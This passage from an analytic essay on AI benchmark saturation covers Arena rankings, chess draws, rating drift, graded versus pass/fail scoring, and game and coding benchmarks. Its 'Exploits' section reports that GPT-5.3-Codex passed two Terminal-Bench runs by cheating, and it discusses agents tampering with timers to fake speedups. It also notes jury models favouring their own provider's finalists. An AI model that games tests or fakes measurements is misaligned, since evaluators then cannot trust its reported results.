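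The jury vote is also a weakness, because eliminated models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, but only 3.7 points for Anthropic's, which could be due to chance. OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, including the top three, so same-provider votes may have contributed to those three models' lead. Murphy points out that the rating formula doesn't account for such effects.

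### Arena

In Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people judge the models' answers. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a user types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Because users keep bringing new requests, there is no fixed question set to leak.

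The leading models are now very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points in the week to September 6, 2026, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1504. All of the top ten scored above 1492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the rankings were unfair. It drew on 2 million votes and 243 models, according to a summary by the AI company Cohere. Some of its authors had submitted Cohere's models to Arena themselves, as they disclose in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted. They made three main criticisms:

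- **Private testing.** Companies could test several unreleased variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.
- **Unequal data.** Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. Access to such data could raise a model's score on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, by up to 112% in relative terms.
- **Retired models.** Arena's removal of older models from the contest made the rankings less reliable.

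Arena replied that any company may test variants, and that choosing the best of 50 adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the 112% figure does not measure people's votes.

The 11-point figure is believable. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would look about 14 points too strong on average. In a top ten that spans 15 points, an extra 11 could move a model up several places. Arena now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants.

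Arena is right that the ArenaHard result doesn't measure how the data affects votes, but it has not shown that the data gives no advantage in winning them. Knowing what users ask and which answers they like is a mild form of contamination. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies. It makes $100 million a year from paid evaluations, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

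### Draws in computer chess

Chess engines show how a contest can reach a ceiling. They are far stronger than any human, and from a balanced opening they defend so well that most games end in a draw. Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* reports 1,000-game matches between the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 from different sets of openings. I calculated the last column, treating the games as independent.

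| Openings | Draws | Stockfish's lead in Elo points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 91.6% | 15 | 4.9 |
| Clear advantage for White | 56.9% | 85 | 12.4 |
| Larger advantage for White | 32.9% | 67 | 7.5 |

A match from balanced openings would need more than six times as many games to be as conclusive as a match from the second set. Openings that give White too large an advantage also make a match less conclusive, because each engine then wins when it plays White.

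Tournament organizers therefore impose unbalanced openings. In the 20th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, they arranged the final's openings from least to most unbalanced. Sadler writes in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero had five wins each after 70 games. In the last 30 games, Stockfish won nine and Leela won three. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 36 draws in the 100-game final of 2026, compared with 81 in the final of 2018–19.

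If perfect play from a balanced opening leads to a draw, even a perfect engine cannot beat one that never makes a losing mistake. Unbalanced openings make such mistakes more likely, but organizers have to keep adjusting them, just as they would have to update a question bank. Pohl recommends draw rates of 45% to 60%, and more unbalanced openings as engines get stronger.

### Judges who cannot see a difference

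When people judge the answers, a contest can also reach a ceiling because they no longer notice which one is better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a formula that describes this well. With probability α the choice is a coin flip, and otherwise it follows Bradley–Terry:

P(A wins) = α/2 + (1 − α) · λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

If voters cannot see a difference on 80% of requests and split evenly on those, a model whose answers are always better wins only 60% of the votes. This gives it a lead of 70 points over that opponent, and no further improvement can increase that lead.

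Arena's top three models seem to be an example of this. Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, yet their scores are all within three points of each other. Voters may also simply like the way Opus 4.6 writes. Arena found in 2024 that controlling for length and formatting changed the rankings noticeably, with GPT-4o-mini falling below most frontier models. Collecting more votes would help only slowly, because confirming a two-point lead would take about 116,000 direct votes between the two models, and Fable 5 had about 27,000 votes in total.

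Harder requests can restore some of the differences between models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an Expert leaderboard that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of requests and separates models more sharply. But it has so few votes that its standard errors are about four times as large. In June 2026, Arena also started an agent leaderboard that uses data on users' behavior, such as whether they download the files an agent makes, as well as votes.

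### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bradley–Terry assumes that one number describes a player's strength against everyone, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Rock, paper, scissors breaks this rule, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all pairs play equally often, the three get the same rating, and the formula predicts that each player has a 50% chance of winning any game.

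In such a cycle, the ranking depends on which other models are in the pool. If a copy of B joins, A wins 57% of its games, B 50% and C 43%, which moves A into first place although no model has changed. A company could unintentionally shift a leaderboard this way by entering many similar models.

Cycles can appear even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that language models' choices can form cycles in the same way, because each model combines several consistent rankings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent judgments in all four groups of three models it tested, including one whose models had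 very different win rates. It looked for these inconsistencies on individual requests, so they may partly cancel out in an overall ranking.

Some statistical models, including the one in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), allow for cycles, but these more flexible models need more data. Agent Island's 49 AI models form 1,176 pairs, and for each pair, its 999 games include on average only about five in which both models played and one of them won.

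### Drifting ratings and frozen opponents

Only the differences between contest ratings mean anything, as on an IRT scale, so ratings from different years are hard to compare. With traditional Elo updates, the whole scale can drift. If a weak newcomer starts at 1500, loses 100 points to the others and leaves, the remaining players keep those points without having improved. Fitting all results at once avoids this, but the scale still needs a fixed reference point.

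A frozen model can serve as the anchor. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (now Arena), fixes Mixtral-8x7B at 1114 points in every calculation. Mixtral suits this role because its weights are public, whereas Agent Island can keep GPT-5.5 only as long as OpenAI offers it.

Ratings can shift even when the opponent stays the same, because the judges or the rules can change. If voters come to like Mixtral's answers less, every other model's rating rises. Arena also changed its website so that users could continue a conversation after voting, and the next two models received the winning answer. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Similarly, the same two chess engines can be 15 or 85 points apart depending on the openings they play. The chess engine developer Larry Kaufman warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings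 V2.00 released* that a new top engine would get a much higher rating if it played more of its games from unbalanced openings.

An anchor also stops working once it loses every game. A model 1,600 points ahead of it loses about one game in 10,000, so a match of 1,000 games could not distinguish that model from one 2,000 points ahead. Testers have to add a stronger frozen opponent while the old one still wins sometimes, and each switch adds some error. In January 2026, Pohl anchored his chess engine ratings by setting Stockfish 17.1 to 3854. By November, he was using Stockfish 19, set to 3905.

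## Open-ended environments and scores without a top mark

A contest between models has no maximum score because the opponents keep improving. A test without opponents can avoid a maximum by using an environment that keeps producing new challenges, or a fixed task whose score measures how good the result is and has no upper limit. New challenges don't guarantee an uncapped score, since a game with endless random levels that records only wins and losses still has a maximum of 100%. A fixed task such as speeding up a slow program can separate a model that makes it twice as fast from one that makes it ten times as fast.

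### POET and XLand

POET, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It makes small changes to existing courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tries walkers from one course on others. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch. DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied a similar idea to three-dimensional worlds. A program generated the terrain and game rules, and the training process picked tasks that suited the agent's current skill.

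POET and XLand were built to train agents and don't work well for measuring them. Two runs of POET produce different courses, so the hardest course solved in one run can't be compared with the hardest solved in another. DeepMind measured XLand's agents on a fixed set of held-out tasks. A later version of POET has a score without a top mark, the number of new courses it has generated and solved, but this measures the whole system rather than any one walker.

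### What pass/fail grading throws away

Most tests of language model agents record only whether a run passed, even when the task produces a number. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes but records only whether that time meets a threshold.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* to see how much the scoring method matters. The clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimization problems. Contest scores split its ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. When a run instead passed if it beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten were statistically tied. Partial credit for coming close to the median human didn't help separate them,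 because almost half of all runs had already beaten that human.

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold. The table shows the results with a higher threshold, separately for models released up to the end of 2025 and for later ones.

| Scoring rule | Groups in top ten, earlier models | Earlier models with zero on every problem | Groups in top ten, later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if better than the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 |
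| Pass if as good as the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 0% | 3 |

Requiring a winning score separates some of the newest models, but nearly all the older ones then get zero, so the test can no longer measure how much models have improved. The last rule gives useful results for both generations. With only 40 problems, the evidence for a third group is weaker than the evidence for two.

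### The clipped log-ratio

The rule in the last row is

s = G · min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Here J is the measured quantity, such as speed, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a human or expert reference. G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 otherwise. A result at the baseline scores 0, and a result at the reference scores 1.

Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20, which is a fourfold speedup.

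| Agent's version | Speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 2 |
| 1.25 seconds | 64 | 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 160 | 3 (3.66 without the limit) |

The score uses a logarithm because the credit for two successive improvements should equal the sum of the credits for each. Logarithms are the only continuous functions that meet this requirement for all ratios. They also keep a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total with a linear score, compared with 11% with the log-ratio.

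The limit of 3 keeps weak reference solutions from inflating scores. In one task from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about speeding up real software, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, an agent that doubled the original's speed would score 693 on that task.

But the limit is also a top mark. It affected only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench, so scores still have room to rise for now. Dong and colleagues recommend finding a better reference if many runs reach the limit. In the example above, a 16-fold reference would halve every score below the limit. Anyone who has kept the raw times can recalculate the old results, an advantage over pass/fail records.

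### Where graded scores help

Graded scores help mainly when models already score near the maximum on a pass/fail test. On MLE-bench, which uses past machine learning competitions, a model passed by winning a medal. Pass/fail scoring separated the ten best models into four groups, while graded scoring separated them into only three. On SWE-fficiency, both methods produced four groups. SWE-fficiency's official score is also continuous, but it is a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate, and it placed all seven models in one group.

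Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found a gradable quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in none of the 80 they sampled from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Part of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified is its tests. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions, while agents next to each other in the ranking typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The stricter tests shrank the leading group from 23 agents to five, but still couldn't separate any agent from its neighbor.

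The researchers reran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing the tests only to print the number each one measured. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rates. On a portfolio-optimization task, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two. On another task, the worst model's median error was almost 40 times the best model's.

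These differences are large, but each comes from three runs per model on one task. Over all 13 tasks, graded scores separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail scores separated three, and the evidence for the extra pair is borderline. The rerun shows that pass/fail scoring hides large differences on particular tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that graded scores would change the overall ranking.

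### Limits set by the task itself

A task can also impose a ceiling on the score that isn't in the formula. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, an expert cuts this to 10, and reading the input alone takes 2. No version can be more than 50 times as fast as the original, so the maximum score is log 50 / log 10, or 1.70. The strongest models would cluster just below 1.70, even though the scale goes to 3.

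Most optimization problems have a best possible solution, but usually nobody knows what it is. If several models get the same score, they may be equally able, or they may all be close to the optimum. Draws between chess engines are ambiguous in the same way. Testers can give the models a larger or less explored problem, but that means replacing tasks again.

### SpireClimb

Games offer long tasks with many decisions and a clear result. Epoch AI's SpireClimb uses *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights through a tower that differs in every run. Models play it through the screen, as a person would. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting.

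At that setting, the test has little room left to measure improvement, since GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs. At the hardest setting, *The Epoch Brief* reports win rates of 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17% for Astra and almost zero for the other models tested. It puts the best human players at about 85%, so the models still have plenty of room to improve. But with 100 runs per model, the three-point gap between Sol and Astra would have a standard error of 5.5 points, and confirming it would take about 1,300 runs per model.

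The game is nearly ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. As a check, Ou and Chen also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. This suggests that knowledge of the old game doesn't explain the whole result, although the two games probably share many strategies.

A high score alone is very little evidence of other abilities. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs at the original game's hardest setting with one of its characters. The program learned by playing 13.8 million games on a desktop computer and can't do anything else. A general-purpose model that wins 20% of its runs has probably shown broader ability, but only if its developer didn't train it on the game, and outsiders rarely know whether that happened.

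A model's score in a game may not predict how well it does when the same game is played another way. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, the small model Minitron-8b won none of its solo matches in one game but came second when the models played each other, ahead of GPT-4o. The researchers caution that a single evaluation episode may have biased this ranking.

### Learning from practice in EBR-bench

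EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at a game by playing it (Ou and Burnham, 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*). The game is *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based adventure obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. The benchmark uses a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. Models play this part repeatedly and can keep notes, and only the last playthroughs count.

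In July 2026, the tested models showed no sign of learning, even over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept making the tactical mistake of taking on too much fatigue, which made them run out of cards early. They took on 2.1 units per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks. A strategy guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

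Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a learning score as the result with ten playthroughs minus the result of a separate run with two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

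The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI can't make a person forget the game and start again, so it subtracts a person's first two results from their last two. People knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have lowered those scores and made their learning look larger. However, the records of their games suggest that they were trying. Of the 15 participants, 13 finished.

The main score is the better of two final playthroughs, which favors inconsistent models. For example, a model that scores 11 every time gets 11, while one that scores 8 or 14 with equal probability has an expected best of 12.5, even though it also averages 11 per playthrough.

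### Exploits

Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its EBR-bench attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark was supposed to test. Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026. It checked several other strong models and found no significant effect on their scores.

The strategy was within the rules, and the best human player had used it too. Models now play without the card but are still compared with that player's perfect 21, which puts them at a disadvantage. Banning a strategy the leading model has just discovered also resembles adversarial question writing, because it lowers the score of the model that prompted the change. Epoch AI had good reason to ban the card, but the ban shows that even a complex game may need rule changes once a model becomes strong enough.

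Cheating is a bigger risk with an open score than with a pass/fail one. An agent that tampers with a timer gains at most one pass under pass/fail grading, but it could report a thousandfold speedup under an unlimited score. With the limit of 3 per task, one faked result on a 40-task test can add at most 3/40, or 0.075, to the average. Printing the numbers also makes cheating easier to spot. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, GPT-5.3-Codex passed two runs by cheating, and both runs had conspicuous values.

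### Budgets, scaffolds and costs

Once an agent passes a pass/fail task, more computing time can't raise its score. When the score has no maximum, the agent can keep improving its answer, so the result depends on when the tester stops it. A comparison between models is fair only if they get the same computing time, or if the tester reports how much each one used.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues found that median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four agents with statistically tied pass rates. They recommend reporting cost separately from quality. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, changing the exchange rate between cost and quality reversed 129 of 137 neighboring pairs in the ranking.

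ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another way to score efficiency. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. This distinguishes between models that all finish a level, although the number of actions can't fall below the minimum each level requires.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. According to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, a custom adapter brought the same model close to a perfect score. In EBR-bench, one setting determines how full a model's working memory gets before the software condenses it into a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower setting, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. If every model had used the same setting, the choice of setting could have decided which of two similar models scored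 higher.

In August 2026, Epoch AI began running each model with both settings and reporting the better result, but it stopped in September, partly because of the cost. It also cut the number of runs in its larger experiments from ten to five, which makes the standard error about 41% larger. The benchmark's method went through four versions between July and September 2026, and scores from the first are not directly comparable with later ones.

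### MirrorCode

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new version must reproduce the original's output exactly. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to interpreters, but Epoch AI's leaderboard uses only the 15 it classes as medium or large.

Models could already do part of the MirrorCode benchmark while it was still being built. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks. After the full release, Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimated that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed on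 the most complex programs. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The tasks are long, but the score is an ordinary percentage with a top mark. It also gives no credit for near misses. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein mention that the best AI versions of one program, gotree, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one about date annotations. Scoring the share of tests passed would capture near misses, but no result could score higher than a perfect copy. To raise the ceiling, the developers have to add larger programs.

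Those would be expensive to run. The standard budget is already 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and the leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model (15 programs in two languages, three times each). If each attempt cost $251, testing one model would cost about $23,000. The Decoder describes a single task that took 19 days and cost $2,600. At that price, testing one model would cost $234,000.

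The targets are existing programs, so a model may also have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 targets and keeps the other three private. Three are enough for a rough check for leaks, but too few for a precise comparison.

### Problems nobody has solved

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of math problems with known answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems instead uses problems that no one has solved, so their answers cannot have leaked. Without an answer key, the test needs another way to check answers, such as a program that verifies a proposed construction.

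Each problem works only once, because after a model solves it and the solution is published, later models may learn the solution in training. Testers can still give the problem to saved copies of older models if those copies have no internet access, but they can't use it to compare the new models that most need testing.

The remaining problems also make a different test from the original set. Suppose a model solves 3 of 50 open problems and its successor solves 3 of the other 47. The successor is probably stronger, because the easiest problems are gone, but the scores don't show by how much. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it. Some may need only a clever search that nobody has tried, while others may be out of reach for decades.

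The results are also imprecise. If the problems are treated as a random sample, 3 solutions out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 17%. A solution to an important problem is strong evidence that a model can do original mathematics, whatever its overall success rate. But a list of open problems is a poor way to track steady progress from one model to the next, and mathematicians have to keep finding new problems whose solutions a program can check.
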